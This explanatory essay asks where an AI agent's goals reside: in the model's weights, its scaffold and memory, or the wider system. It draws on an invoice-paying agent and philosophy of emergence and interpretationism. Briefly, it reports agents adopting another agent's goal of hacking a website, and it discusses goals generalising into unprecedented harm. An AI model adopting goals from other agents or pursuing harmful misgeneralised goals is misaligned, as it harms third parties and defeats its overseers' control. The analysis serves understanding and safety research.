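# Whether goals belong to the model or to the whole agent system around it

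## What are the parts of an AI agent, and what is meant by its goal?

An AI agent is a computer system that carries out a task in many steps, each depending on the result of the one before. Its main part is a trained model, today nearly always a large language model, which is a neural network that takes in text and outputs more text. Ordinary software feeds the model text and performs the actions specified in its output. Companies use agents to write code, search the web and process documents. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) quotes the programmer Simon Willison's definition that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

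An agent's goal is harder to locate than its tools or its loop. The goal might lie in the trained network, in the software and stored text around the network, or in the whole system, including the people who use it. The answer matters because when an agent pursues the wrong thing, someone has to know what to correct.

### The model and what surrounds it

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers set by training, which normally stay fixed while the model is in use. Its context is the text it receives at a given step. The rest of the agent is the scaffold, the software that builds the context, runs the model repeatedly, executes the actions and ends the run. Many engineers call this the "harness" instead. Some writers use "scaffold" for what developers assemble before a run and "harness" for the program that executes the run. However, Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026) point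 out in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* that the program keeps rebuilding the scaffold's contents during the run, so the two phases overlap.

*What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) lists four things a harness, or scaffold, must supply: a loop, an interface to tools, management of the context, and some control that does not rely on the model's obedience. Without the loop, the model generates one answer and stops. Without the controls, the system still acts, but nobody can tell whether it did what it reported.

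*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes the parts in more detail. The model, or "learned core", outputs plans, choices of tool and the inputs for each tool. An orchestration layer builds the prompts, stores the memory, and holds the rules on permissions, retries and stopping. The tools carry out the work and return their results as text. A narrow, text-only interface connects the core to the rest of the system, and this is the "cut" in the title. The name alludes to Descartes's division of mind from body, but the paper makes no metaphysical claim and uses the term to compare designs that strengthen or weaken the boundary.

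A rule in the scaffold reaches the model only if the scaffold writes it into the context. Suppose a scaffold blocks every payment above £5,000, but the context does not mention the limit. The model may well output a request to pay £9,000, and the refusal will be the first sign of the rule in its input.

Changing the scaffold can alter an agent's results a good deal. Gertler and colleagues cite a test on 50 mobile-app programming tasks in which the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 2% in one scaffold and 12% in another. The test measured ability on a small set of tasks, so it does not show that changing the scaffold also changes an agent's goals. The model and scaffold are also not fully independent, since developers train some models further with particular scaffolds.

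### One cycle of the loop

Suppose an agent pays a company's invoices. It has a trained model, a system prompt (standing instructions at the top of the context) that requires it to pay every valid invoice on time, a memory file of notes from earlier weeks, a payment tool, and a manager who gives it instructions. On Monday the manager types, "Please clear this week's invoices."

1. The scaffold builds the context. It joins the system prompt, the descriptions of the tools, the memory file and the manager's message into one long text. The scaffold behind *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), a test of AI agents, puts its system prompt together from six kinds of material, one of which is memory from earlier sessions.
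2. The model outputs text. Some of it may be reasoning. Some of it is a tool call, a passage in a fixed format that names a tool and its inputs; here, a request for the list of unpaid invoices.
3. The scaffold parses the call, checks it against the permissions and runs it. The model only ever emits text, so, as *Phronix* (2026) notes, a tool takes every step that touches the world.
4. The result goes back into the context. The list shows three invoices, one of them due on Thursday. The scaffold appends this and sends everything to the model again. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the same procedure in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, where each request stands alone and carries the conversation so far.
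5. A stopping rule applies. If the model's output contains another tool call, the cycle repeats. If it contains only a message to the manager, the loop ends.

The stopping rule belongs partly to the model, whose output triggers it, and partly to the scaffold, which treats that kind of output as the end. The scaffold can also stop the loop on its own, for example when a developer caps the number of turns. Anthropic's documentation for its agent software describes an agent that fixes failing tests in four turns: it runs the tests, reads the files, edits one of them and reruns the tests, then reports success. A cap of two turns would have ended that run before the edit. Under the same cap, the invoice agent might list the invoices, open one and stop without paying any, even though it has the same weights and instructions as an agent that pays them.

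### What lasts and what does not

When the manager opens a new session on Friday, Monday's context is gone. Paying Monday's invoices did not change the model's weights either because, as *Practical Assessment of Agentic Systems in Acoustics* (2026) notes, only retraining changes the knowledge they hold. Information can carry over through persistent memory, which is stored text that the scaffold puts back into the context. If the agent noted on Monday that a supplier's bank needs two extra days, Friday's context contains that note.

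The context can change even within a session. Models accept only so much text, so when a conversation grows too long, the scaffold replaces older messages with a summary, which engineers call compaction. Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in a conversation may be lost this way, and advises developers to put lasting rules in a file that the software inserts into every request. If the manager types "hold anything above £10,000 for me" at nine o'clock, the instruction could be gone by the afternoon, but if it were in that file, the model would receive it at every step. People also can't always inspect the full compacted history. In Codex, it includes an encrypted item that, according to Bolin, preserves the model's "latent understanding" of the conversation.

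The running scaffold can also be replaced. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted service that keeps a log of each session outside the scaffold, so that if one copy of the scaffold crashes, another can read the log and resume from the last event. An agent that pays invoices from Monday to Friday may therefore have no single process that runs the whole time. It has fixed weights and stored text, which the software combines each time it runs.

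### What counts as a goal

As a working definition, a goal is an outcome that a system's behaviour tends to bring about even when circumstances change. This definition comes from a literature mostly about organisms and simple machines. Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, take two features from that literature, persistence and plasticity. Persistence is returning to course after a disturbance, as when the noise of passing whales draws a homing torpedo aside and it turns back towards the ship once they have gone. Plasticity is finding the way to the goal from different starting points. They measure persistence by how much more likely than chance a move towards the goal is, and plasticity by how much longer the system's path is than a direct one. By these measures, goal-directedness is a matter of degree, and a system can do well on one and badly on the other.

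The invoice agent shows persistence if it tries again before the due date after the payment tool returns an error. It shows plasticity if it still pays on time when an invoice arrives as a scanned letter. How wide a range of changes to require is a matter of judgement. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, imagines a thermostat whose output someone has rewired from a heater to an air conditioner. When the room cools, the thermostat signals for heat, but the signal runs the air conditioner and makes the room colder. The thermostat moves the room toward the set temperature only while the machinery around it stays the same.

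An effect can be reliable without being a goal. Every payment the agent makes lowers the company's bank balance, but if a large customer payment raises the balance, the agent doesn't spend more to bring it back down.

The definition still covers too much. A marble in a bowl rolls back to the bottom from any side and after any nudge, but nobody thinks it has a goal. In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau considers several attempts to exclude such cases. One requires that at least two independent forces restore the state. A steel pendulum hanging above a magnet meets this requirement, because gravity and magnetism both pull the bob back, but it has no goal either. Bedau attributes the failure to defining goals without mentioning value. Lee and McShea report no consensus on the right conditions. The definition is therefore best treated as a minimum, and theories of what makes a goal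 real disagree about what else is required.

A goal is also different from an instruction, though people confuse the two. An instruction is text that asks for an outcome. It may give an agent a goal, but an agent can also fail to act on an instruction, or work steadily towards something nobody requested.

A subtler confusion is to mistake an agent's reward for its goal. A reward is a score that a training procedure uses to adjust the model's weights. Suppose developers trained the invoice agent's model in simulated offices and gave it a point whenever an invoice's status changed to "paid". The model receives no points in use, but training might have left it with a tendency to pay invoices, to change their status, or to do something else that accompanied both in the simulation. Levine notes that a system trained on a reward often does not adopt the reward as its aim, especially when conditions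 in use differ from those in training.

### Where is "pay on time"?

We can ask which text states the invoice agent's goal, what represents that goal while the agent works, and what change would remove it.

The system prompt states the goal explicitly, and the memory file and the manager may repeat it. The suppliers' terms of trade, which nobody in the company wrote, state something close to it.

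The aim is represented in the context, which contains the words stating it at every step. Something inside the model must also respond to those words, or they would not influence its output. That response might be specific to due dates, or it might only reflect a general tendency to follow system prompts. A calendar rule in the scaffold that starts the agent each morning serves the aim without representing it anywhere in the model. The manager also has the aim in mind.

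Of the three questions, "What would make the goal go away?" is the most revealing and the easiest to misread. The answer shows what the goal depends on, but not where it is located. Deleting the line from the system prompt might end the punctual payments, or it might not, since training text contains many invoices that people pay by their due dates. A cap on turns could also end the payments without changing the prompt or the model's weights. So could cutting off the electricity, though nobody would say the goal is in the power supply.

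Substituting parts of the agent is a sharper test. If we change "on time" to "as late as the contract allows" and the agent then delays each payment just as skillfully, that phrase determines which aim the agent pursues. But the phrase would have no effect if the model had no tendency to follow instructions, and a different model in the same scaffold might not follow it.

### Three answers and an early warning

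There are three candidate answers to the question of where an agent's goals are.

- In the weights. Training gives the model lasting tendencies towards certain outcomes, and prompts only supply the occasion for them. If so, the same goals should turn up when developers put the model in quite different scaffolds.
- In the scaffold and memory. The model is a general-purpose component, and the aim comes from the text and rules around it. If so, the aim should survive a change of model and change with an edit to the files.
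- In the wider system. Only the arrangement of model, scaffold, tools and users pursues anything. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) leans this way: its definition denies that a stateless language model is an agent, because such a model has no memory and pursues no goals across interactions, and it counts as an agent a system that keeps context and works towards objectives its user has set.

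An agent's goals can have different sources. "Pay on time" could depend mostly on the prompt, while a reluctance to pay an obviously forged invoice could come from training. On an older view, software has no goals, and the only goal here is the manager's. Levine thinks this view is right for calculators but less and less useful for agents, and cites a July 2026 incident in which hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking the site Hugging Face. That goal came from another AI agent rather than a human.

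The philosophical issue predates most of these systems. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, warned that people had begun to use "large language model" both for the bare model and for the assistants that companies build on it. In Shanahan's example, a user asks a simple question-answering program, BOT, which country lies south of Rwanda. The software adds the question to the end of a hidden script in which a human talks to a knowledgeable AI, and the model continues the script with "Burundi". The bare model has predicted which words are likely to come next, and Shanahan considers it a category mistake to confuse that with knowing where Burundi is. It at least makes sense to ask whether the whole system has beliefs, although the answer is still no for something as simple as BOT. The question becomes more serious when a system can consult the world and correct itself,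 but it still applies only to the system as a whole.

Shanahan was writing about belief, knowledge and reasoning, and his argument does not apply unchanged to goals. It depends on access to the world. A bare model cannot check whether a payment arrived, whereas the invoice agent has a tool that reports back. But a tendency to push towards an outcome could be present in the weights even if it has no effect without a scaffold. Training has also changed since 2022. Shanahan held that a model fine-tuned on human preferences is still a model of human text, slightly skewed. That description is harder to defend for a model trained by reinforcement learning to act through tools. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* observes that such a model can still have the same text interface. The distinction between model and system therefore holds for current agents, but it does not settle how much of a goal comes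 from the model.

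## What does it mean to say that a goal emerges?

People who attribute an agent's goals to the whole system often say that the goals emerge from it. They may mean that nobody could have foreseen the goals, or even described them, by studying the parts. They may also mean that the goals are something extra in the world, with effects that the parts and their arrangement would not produce. It is easy to mistake evidence that a goal was unforeseen for evidence that it is something extra.

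Most accounts of emergence hold that an emergent thing depends on its parts but also has some autonomy from them. The current version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* gives the example of a tornado. A tornado depends at every moment on the air and dust that compose it, yet people can understand tornadoes well without knowing any particle physics. The accounts disagree about what kind of autonomy this is.

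Paul Teller proposed in 1992 that a property of a whole is emergent if we cannot define it by the properties that any single part has on its own. This definition is too broad to help here, and Teller admitted that it includes some fairly uninteresting cases. A pair of scissors cuts and a single blade doesn't, so cutting would be emergent. The invoice agent's goal would be emergent too, because the weights alone do not determine whether the agent pays early or late. In this sense, the model and the prompt produce the goal together, which a defender of any of the three answers about location could accept.

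### Epistemic emergence

Epistemic emergence concerns the limits of what people can work out about a complex system. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes two common forms, one about prediction and one about concepts.

In the predictive form, a property emerges if nobody could have predicted it from a thorough knowledge of the parts and the laws that govern them. Authors disagree on whether "nobody" covers only people in practice or also an ideal knower. *Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997) gives the most exact version, for systems made of small parts that change from one moment to the next according to a rule. A large-scale state of such a system is weakly emergent if we can derive it from the rule and the external conditions, but only by simulation, which means applying the rule repeatedly until the state appears or fails to appear.

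Bedau's example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours were alive a moment earlier, and a living cell survives only with two or three living neighbours. Some starting patterns are easy to forecast, such as a block of four living cells, which never changes. But the R pentomino, a pattern of just five cells, throws out debris and small travelling shapes in all directions. Although the rule is completely known, as far as anyone can tell, the only way to find out whether the pattern grows for ever is to let it run.

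A long run of an AI agent looks similar. To derive the agent's three-hundredth output from its weights and code, we would compute the first output, add it to the context, compute the next, and so on, which is the same as running the agent. But Bedau's definition requires that no shorter derivation exists, and nobody has proved this for a language model.

An agent's goal is often the easiest thing to predict about it. Anyone who reads "pay every valid invoice on time" in the system prompt will expect punctual payments, without knowing which files the agent will open first. This prediction is based on experience with similar agents rather than derived from the weights, so the goal may still be emergent in Bedau's sense. But surprise is a poor sign of a goal, because when a system reaches the same end from many starting points, people can predict the result even if they can't predict the steps.

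Berenstain argues in *Strengthening Weak Emergence* that emergence requires compressible large-scale states as well as the lack of a shortcut. States are compressible if they have a description much shorter than a full list of their details. "Pays before the due date", for example, summarizes a great many runs in five words. A random string of outputs might be just as hard to derive, but it would have no such summary.

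In the conceptual form of epistemic emergence, a pattern emerges if it is real and lawlike but the concepts of the lower-level science cannot capture it. The older encyclopedia entry illustrates this with Jerry Fodor's "immortal economist", who tries in vain to derive the principles of economics from physics and the distribution of physical qualities in space and time. An engineer who tried to define "overdue" in terms of matrix multiplications would have the same trouble, because a database entry, a scanned letter and a line in an email can all report an overdue invoice but produce very different numbers inside the model. On this reading, "pay on time" emerges because describing the regularity requires the concepts of accounting. This does not imply any new forces or powers.

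### Ontological emergence

Ontological emergence depends on how the world is, regardless of what anyone knows. C. D. Broad gave the classic account in 1925. He thought that nature might contain "trans-ordinal" laws, which connect one level of organisation with the next. Such a law would state that whenever components of certain kinds stand in a certain arrangement, the whole has a certain property. The law would be a basic fact that does not follow from the laws for the components. Even a "mathematical archangel" who knew everything about the lower level could not predict the property without first observing an instance. The property is emergent because the law is irreducible, and the archangel's failure to predict it is only a result of this.

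In most later accounts, the new property also brings new causal powers, some of which act on the parts themselves. Philosophers call this downward causation. The current encyclopedia entry places Silberstein and McGeever's *The search for ontological emergence* (1999) among the accounts that posit fundamentally new powers, forces or laws belonging to the whole. A power is not fundamentally new if it results from adding up what the parts do in their arrangement, however complicated the adding up.

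If the invoice agent's goal were emergent in this way, the weights, code and context would not fully determine what the agent does. Once someone connected a model to a payment tool and a memory file, a goal would arise under a law of its own and then push the computation towards payment.

Many philosophers doubt that anything is emergent in this sense. Brian McLaughlin, quoted in the current entry, says there is "not a scintilla of evidence" for such new powers. Defenders answer that physicists have added basic interactions before, such as the weak nuclear force, when the known ones could not explain the data. Another objection, called collapse, is that if the parts produce a new effect whenever someone arranges them in a certain way, we can say that they always had a hidden disposition to do so, and the supposed power of the whole becomes a power of the parts. For the invoice agent, "the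 system acquired a goal" could become "the model always had a disposition to pursue payment when given such a prompt and such a tool", which sounds much more like the view that goals are in the weights.

### What "weak emergence" means

Authors use "weak emergence" in incompatible ways. The older encyclopedia entry classed Bedau's notion as epistemological. Bedau had already rejected that label, arguing that whether a shortcut around simulation exists does not depend on what anyone knows, and that even a calculator of unlimited speed would have to simulate. The current entry, by Timothy O'Connor, and Wilson's *Précis of Metaphysical Emergence* (2024) both treat weak and strong emergence as kinds of ontological emergence.

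The simplest remedy is to reserve "epistemic emergence" for cases that involve only limits on prediction or description, including Bedau's, and "ontological emergence" for cases that involve new powers. Wilson's Weak emergence lies between the two and is best identified by Wilson's name.

Wilson defines both kinds of emergence in terms of powers, meaning what a feature enables a thing to bring about. A feature is Strongly emergent if it depends on a lower-level feature and has at least one power that the lower-level feature lacks. It is Weakly emergent if it depends on a lower-level feature and has only some of that feature's powers. Having fewer powers can make a feature distinct, as Wilson illustrates with thirst. Your exact brain state has the power to make you reach for a drink, along with many powers that depend on its fine detail. If that detail had been slightly different, you would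 still have been thirsty and reached for a drink. Thirst therefore has its own set of powers, even though the brain state has all of them too.

The invoice agent's goal fits this pattern. The computation under way on Wednesday has the power to produce a payment request, and to produce it in specific words after a specific amount of reasoning. The goal of paying on time has only the power to get the invoice paid. On Wilson's account, the goal would be real and distinct from the computation, but it would add nothing to what the computation can do.

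### Kim's exclusion argument

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim argued that there are no causes of this kind. He was disputing the claim that mental states have effects of their own, beyond those of brain states, but his argument applies easily to software. Wilson divides it into six premises and notes that each is rejected by some philosophers. In the version below, the goal is "pay on time" and the effect is a payment request.

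1. The goal depends on the computation. If the same computation occurs, so does the same goal. Substance dualists deny this kind of dependence.
2. The goal and the computation are both real. Eliminativists deny that the goal is.
3. The goal has effects, among them the payment request. Epiphenomenalists hold that it has none.
4. The goal is distinct from the computation. Reductive physicalists, Kim among them, say that the two are identical.
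5. Every lower-level effect has a sufficient lower-level cause, so the computation is enough to produce the request. Defenders of Strong emergence reject this.
6. Effects do not regularly have two separate sufficient causes, as a window does when two rocks hit it together. Defenders of Weak emergence allow an exception.

The premises cannot all be true. The goal causes the request (premise 3), the computation is enough to cause it (premise 5), and the goal and the computation are both real and different from each other (premises 2 and 4). The request therefore has two sufficient causes, which premise 6 rules out as a regular occurrence.

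The same problem arises if the goal causes only other things at its own level, such as a plan to check the bank balance. That plan also depends on a computation, so the goal could cause the plan only by causing that computation, which already has a sufficient cause.

Kim also gave a version of the argument that does not use premise 5. If the computation is enough for the goal, and the goal is enough for the request, then the computation is enough for the request, and the goal is unnecessary. Those who believe in new powers cannot answer this version by denying that the lower level is causally complete. Some respond by denying that the emergent property exists at the same moment as its base. O'Connor, for example, has argued that the base causes the property, which appears later.

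Wilson answers that two causes compete only if each exercises a separate power, as two rocks do. The goal's power to produce the request is one of the computation's powers, and the agent exercises it once. But the goal then contributes nothing that the computation did not already contribute, and a critic can ask why anyone should count it as a further thing. The current encyclopedia entry calls this the challenge from parsimony. We could instead treat "the goal" as a convenient name for a similarity between many computations. Wilson replies that the burden of proof lies with those who want to explain goals away, but someone who gives more weight to simplicity can reasonably disagree.

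### The interventionist reply

Another reply is to question Kim's view that a cause is enough to bring about its effect. On the interventionist approach, which James Woodward has done most to develop, one thing causes another if some intervention that changes the first would also change the second.

Suppose we replace "on time" in the system prompt with "by the due date". Every number inside the model changes a little, but the agent still pays on Wednesday. If we instead replace it with "as late as the contract allows", the numbers change again, and this time the payment date changes too. The date depends on the goal and doesn't depend on most of the numerical detail. The exact pattern of numbers was sufficient for the Wednesday payment, but a slightly different pattern would also have produced it. Saying that the agent paid on Wednesday "because it aims to pay on time" therefore identifies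 what made the difference.

Christian List and Peter Menzies conclude from cases like this that when the effect would survive small changes in the lower-level state, the higher-level state is the difference-making cause and that exact lower-level state is not. In *Intervening in the Exclusion Argument*, Woodward (2014) defends an interventionist treatment that differs from theirs in some respects. *Functionalism, interventionism, and higher-order causation* attributes to Woodward the claim that Kim's argument cannot be stated coherently in interventionist terms.

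A test of a causal claim normally holds other possible causes fixed. To show that the goal does nothing, we would have to change the goal while holding the computation fixed, which premise 1 makes impossible. Woodward (2011), in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, concludes that exclusion arguments rest on mistaken assumptions of this sort about how to test causes when one depends on another. Critics object that if nobody can change the goal without changing the computation, no experiment can show that the goal, rather than the computation, had the effect. Woodward answers that the rule about holding other causes fixed was never meant to apply to a state and its own basis. This seems right as a description of how scientists work. For example, researchers testing a drug for high blood pressure don't try to lower the pressure while keeping every molecule of blood in place.

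So goals can be causes in a useful sense even if they have no new powers. But we can't use this test to locate a goal, because the wording of the prompt and the manager's wishes also make a difference to the payment date.

### Can software have new powers?

An AI agent is a much harder case for a believer in ontological emergence than a brain is, because people built its lower level and can inspect it. Suppose the company keeps a complete log of the invoice agent's week, including the weights, the scaffold's code, every message and tool result, and the random seeds (the starting numbers the software uses to generate its "random" choices between possible next words). An engineer can then repeat the week. The weights and the first context determine a score for each possible next word, and the seed determines which word the software picks. The same steps produce each later word, and the code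 and the log determine the rest of each cycle. Together they determine every payment request and every pattern in the requests, including their punctuality.

So a trans-ordinal law isn't needed to explain the machine's output. If the goal had a power of its own, the machine would at some step output a word that the weights, context and seed do not produce, and the replay would differ from the log even though nothing had malfunctioned. Computer engineers have no reason to expect this. Wilson defends Strong emergence in other cases but thinks artificial complex systems such as the Game of Life clearly lack it.

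Exact replay can fail for ordinary reasons. Parallel chips may add numbers in a different order and round them differently, and some software draws its randomness from physical noise. Daria Kim (*What Is Emerging in Artificial Intelligence Systems?*, Max Planck Law, 2024) grants that reproducing all the conditions may be unfeasible in practice, but holds that the same inputs under the same conditions would give the same output. Bedau's definition handles chance more neatly by counting each accidental event as an external condition, so we can still derive the outcome once we add those events to the log.

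Even the minimal definition of a goal requires it to influence behaviour, so an emergent property with no effects could not be a goal. A believer could still claim that such a property exists, as some philosophers do about consciousness, and no replay could rule it out.

The argument assumes that the engineer has all the parts and knows how they fit together. An engineer with only the weights could not start the replay, because there would be no prompt and no tool results. The argument therefore does not support the view that goals are in the weights. It shows only that the whole agent system has no powers beyond those its parts have when arranged as they are.

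Daria Kim goes further and finds that the predictive capacity of neural networks is at most weakly emergent, and that attributing human-like agency to them is as bizarre as personifying crystal growth. The finding about predictive capacity is sound, but the comparison with crystals doesn't follow from it. A homing torpedo's behavior can also be derived from its components, yet the torpedo still returns to its target after a disturbance. Derivability is compatible with Wilson's Weak emergence, and so with the claim that a goal is a real pattern that different computations can share. It is also compatible with interpretationism, on which having a goal amounts to being best explained and predicted as having one.

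### The user complicates the argument

So far the manager has been a source of messages, and a request like "Please clear this week's invoices" has been one more line in the log. Bedau's definition permits this, because anything that enters an open system from outside counts as an external condition.

But the wider system also includes the human manager, whose decisions we can't reproduce by running source code. The reproducibility of software has no bearing on the old dispute over whether human decisions follow entirely from lower-level physical processes. Wilson argues that there is good reason to believe in a Strongly emergent form of free will. Wilson also thinks the best case for Strong emergence in artefacts such as tables and statues comes from the minds that give them their functions, so their status depends on what we conclude about those minds.

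If Wilson is right about free will, a manager and a software agent that pay invoices together form a system that contains an ontologically emergent power. But this power belongs to the manager, who had it before the company bought the software. To show that the *combination* has an emergent goal, someone would have to find a power that appears only when the two work together and that does not follow from how each responds to the other. Michael Kirchhoff has defended ontological emergence for distributed cognition, in which people and their tools share a cognitive task, but the presence of a person is not enough to establish that kind of emergence.

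People also determine what the agent's outputs count as. The log records that the payment tool sent certain data to a bank. Whether this was a payment, and whether it was on time, depends on banks, contracts and suppliers, so neither fact follows from the weights and code. A complete derivation of the agent's behaviour could therefore leave out the fact that interests the manager most. This is another case of the conceptual form of epistemic emergence, but here some of the missing concepts come from outside the machine.

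### Can mathematics show that the higher level is real?

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel has tried to settle much of this dispute by measurement. His theory of causal emergence compares a detailed description of a system with a coarser one to determine which has the stronger causal structure. In Quanta Magazine's *A Theory of Reality as More Than the Sum of Its Parts* (2017), Hoel says it is a way of claiming that "your agent description is really real". If the theory worked, it could justify describing the invoice agent in terms of goals.

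The measure is effective information. As Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, defines it, we set the system to each of its *n* possible states equally often and see what state comes next. For each starting state, we compare the distribution of its effects with the average distribution over all starting states. The size of the difference, in bits, is how much that state matters to the future. Effective information is the mean of these values:

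EI = (1/*n*) × Σ D(effects of state *i* ‖ average effects)

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. EI is zero if every state leads to the same mixture of outcomes, and it reaches its maximum when each state leads to its own unique successor.

*Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems (2023)*, a survey of the field, illustrates the theory with a system of four states. From A, B or C, the system moves to A, B or C with a probability of one third each. From D, it always stays put. If we start it in each state a quarter of the time, the average distribution after one step is also ¼ for every state.

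- Starting from A, B or C raises the probability of three outcomes from ¼ to ⅓. Each of these starting states therefore scores log₂(4/3), or about 0.415 bits.
- Starting from D raises the probability of D from ¼ to 1, which scores log₂ 4, or 2 bits.
- The mean is (3 × 0.415 + 2) / 4, or about 0.81 bits.

We can now group A, B and C into one state called "moving" and leave D as "fixed". Each of these two states always leads to itself. If we set each one half the time, each scores log₂ 2, so the effective information is 1 bit. The coarser description scores higher even though it leaves out detail. That detail is noise, since knowing that the system is in B rather than A doesn't help us predict what happens next. Hoel shows that the gap widens as more random states are added alongside the one fixed state, with the detailed score falling towards zero while the grouped score stays at 1.

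The objection is that the two scores come from different experiments. Setting "moving" and "fixed" half the time each means putting the system in D half the time and in A, B and C one sixth of the time each. The four-state calculation put it in D only a quarter of the time. If we use the same interventions for both descriptions, the gain disappears:

| How often we set each state | Four states | Two states |
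|---|---|---|
| A, B, C and D: ¼ each | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits |
| A, B and C: ⅙ each; D: ½ | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The reported gain is the difference between the top-left and bottom-right cells of the table. The grouping changes how often we choose each intervention, but it adds no information about the future. The detailed description does equally well when we choose the interventions at the better frequencies.

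Aaronson criticised Hoel's theory in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn't)*, and Hoel wrote a response. *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation (2022)* credits Aaronson with a related point about effective information: if we weight states by how often the system visits them, the coarser level no longer scores higher overall. The paper replies that, among many combinations of measures and ways of choosing interventions, only this one showed no causal emergence, and that some individual transitions showed a gain even there. Hoel's revision of the theory, *Causal Emergence 2.0 (2025)*, acknowledges that the first version needed to weight all states equally. The revision builds on other causal measures, which show gains at the coarser level under various weightings, including weighting by how often the system visits each state.

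The revision may resolve the complaint about weightings, but it doesn't turn causal emergence into ontological emergence, because Hoel accepts that the detailed level fixes every coarser one. "Moving" and "fixed" have no powers that A, B, C and D lack. A higher score is a good reason to use the coarser description, and perhaps to think that it identifies real divisions in the system, which is close to Wilson's Weak emergence.

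Anyone applying the original measure to an AI agent would find it hard to avoid choosing which interventions to use. The agent's lower-level states include every text that could fill its context, so weighting them equally would mean feeding it almost nothing but gibberish, and the invoice agent would probably respond by paying nobody. If we weighted ordinary office messages heavily instead, a description in terms of paying on time might score very well. The score would then depend on someone's earlier decision about which situations the agent's goal should cover.

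## Are goals real features of a system or a way of describing it?

A marble rolls back to the bottom of a bowl and a homing torpedo swings back towards its target ship, yet only the torpedo seems to have a goal. Philosophers disagree about why. Interpretationists think the difference is that treating the torpedo as having a goal helps us predict what it will do. Representationalists look for a state inside the torpedo that represents the ship and guides the torpedo towards it. Organisational theorists think neither object has a goal of its own, because neither keeps itself in existence. Which theory we accept affects where we should look for an AI agent's goal, and whether it has one at all.

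### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, we calculate its behavior from its material state and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume that it works as its makers intended, as we do with an alarm clock. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it should believe and want, and expect it to act accordingly. People who play against a chess program usually take the intentional stance. They can expect it to take an undefended queen, even though they could never calculate its next move by hand from its code.

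For Dennett, a system that we can reliably predict in this way really does have beliefs and goals. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) apply this view, called interpretationism, to language models in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* They explain that, on this view, having beliefs and goals requires patterns in a system's overall behaviour, but no particular internal arrangement or consciousness. Very simple creatures could qualify.

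The marble doesn't qualify, because we can already predict its path from mechanics, and attributing a goal to it would add nothing. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, excludes pocket calculators for a similar reason. A calculator doesn't keep seeking out or maintaining any state, so saying that it aims at correct sums adds nothing.

Dennett saw goals as more than a convenience for observers. Shanahan points out that when people say their phone "thinks we're in the car park", they understand this as a turn of phrase. Dennett made a stronger claim in "Real Patterns" (1991), where he argued that a pattern is real if it allows a description of the data that is shorter than a complete list, whether or not anyone has noticed it. By that test, the invoice agent's punctuality is real even if nobody opens its logs. Dennett did accept that two observers might find different patterns in the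 same behaviour, one simpler and the other with fewer exceptions, and that there may be no deeper fact about which is correct.

It is less clear that chatbots show the right sort of pattern. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) consider whether a chatbot's outputs are stable enough to count as promoting goals, and reach only a tentative verdict. Agents are easier to assess because they act over many steps and have to deal with the results, which can show persistence and plasticity that a single conversation rarely reveals.

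For an interpretationist, a goal belongs to the whole system whose behaviour we are predicting. Speed similarly belongs to a whole car, although it depends on the engine and wheels. The goal of paying on time belongs at least to the agent system, since the bare model never pays anyone. But we can apply the same method to smaller and larger systems. Dung thinks that we can best predict a sufficiently complex foundation model, meaning a general-purpose model trained on a great deal of text, by attributing to it the goal of accurate text prediction. We can also predict the whole accounts department, including the manager, as something that aims to pay on time. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, suggests another candidate, a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation. Interpretationism therefore allows several systems, some inside others, to have goals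 at once.

### Which goal does the behaviour show?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that we can't measure goal-directedness objectively, by behaviour or any other means. Their main example is a mouse in a maze that may or may not want some cheese. On the behavioural definition they criticise, the mouse is directed at the cheese to the extent that we can predict its movements by assuming it is trying to reach the cheese.

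Suppose a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it turns. Random wandering works as well as the best possible strategy, so we can't tell by watching whether the mouse is trying to reach it. Rajcic and Søgaard regard puzzles like this as technical problems that researchers could easily address. Granularity troubles them more. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want that piece of cheese, any cheese, food in general, or cheese now but not tomorrow. However precisely we specify a goal, we can add another condition and ask whether the mouse wants that too.

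The invoice agent has the same problem. A year of punctual payments fits the goals "pay on time", "pay on time and in full", "avoid complaints from suppliers" and "change each invoice's status to 'paid' before the due date". Some experiments would distinguish between them. For example, we could have the bank reject a payment while the database still shows it as paid. If the agent checks the bank and pays again, it isn't only trying to change the status. But we can only test the alternatives we have thought of, and each test leaves others possible.

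Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measurement of goal-directedness captures how well a formal model fits a system, not an underlying property of the system. They think Dennett's followers should accept this, since the intentional stance permits several equally good interpretations. Dung, who also follows Dennett on this point, disagrees and holds that minimal goal-directedness consists of objective patterns of behaviour, which the stance helps us see.

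I'd compare this to measuring a coastline.

A coastline's length depends on how finely we measure it, but some figures are wrong at any scale. Likewise, "pay on time" and "pay on time and in full" may both describe the agent well, while "pay as late as possible" describes it badly. The granularity argument shows that "What is its goal?" may have no single exact answer, but not that all answers are equally good. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using such measures as practical tools, provided that researchers state their assumptions.

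### Situations nobody has tried

A goal that fits all of a system's past behaviour might still fail to predict what it does next. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised this problem in a comment on *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (2021), an essay by jbkjr. In many arguments about AI risk, having the wrong goal leads a system to do something harmful that it has never done before. But if "it has this goal" only means "this goal predicts its behaviour", the evidence for the goal comes entirely from harmless situations. Shah asked why the prediction should still hold in a situation where it implies human extinction.

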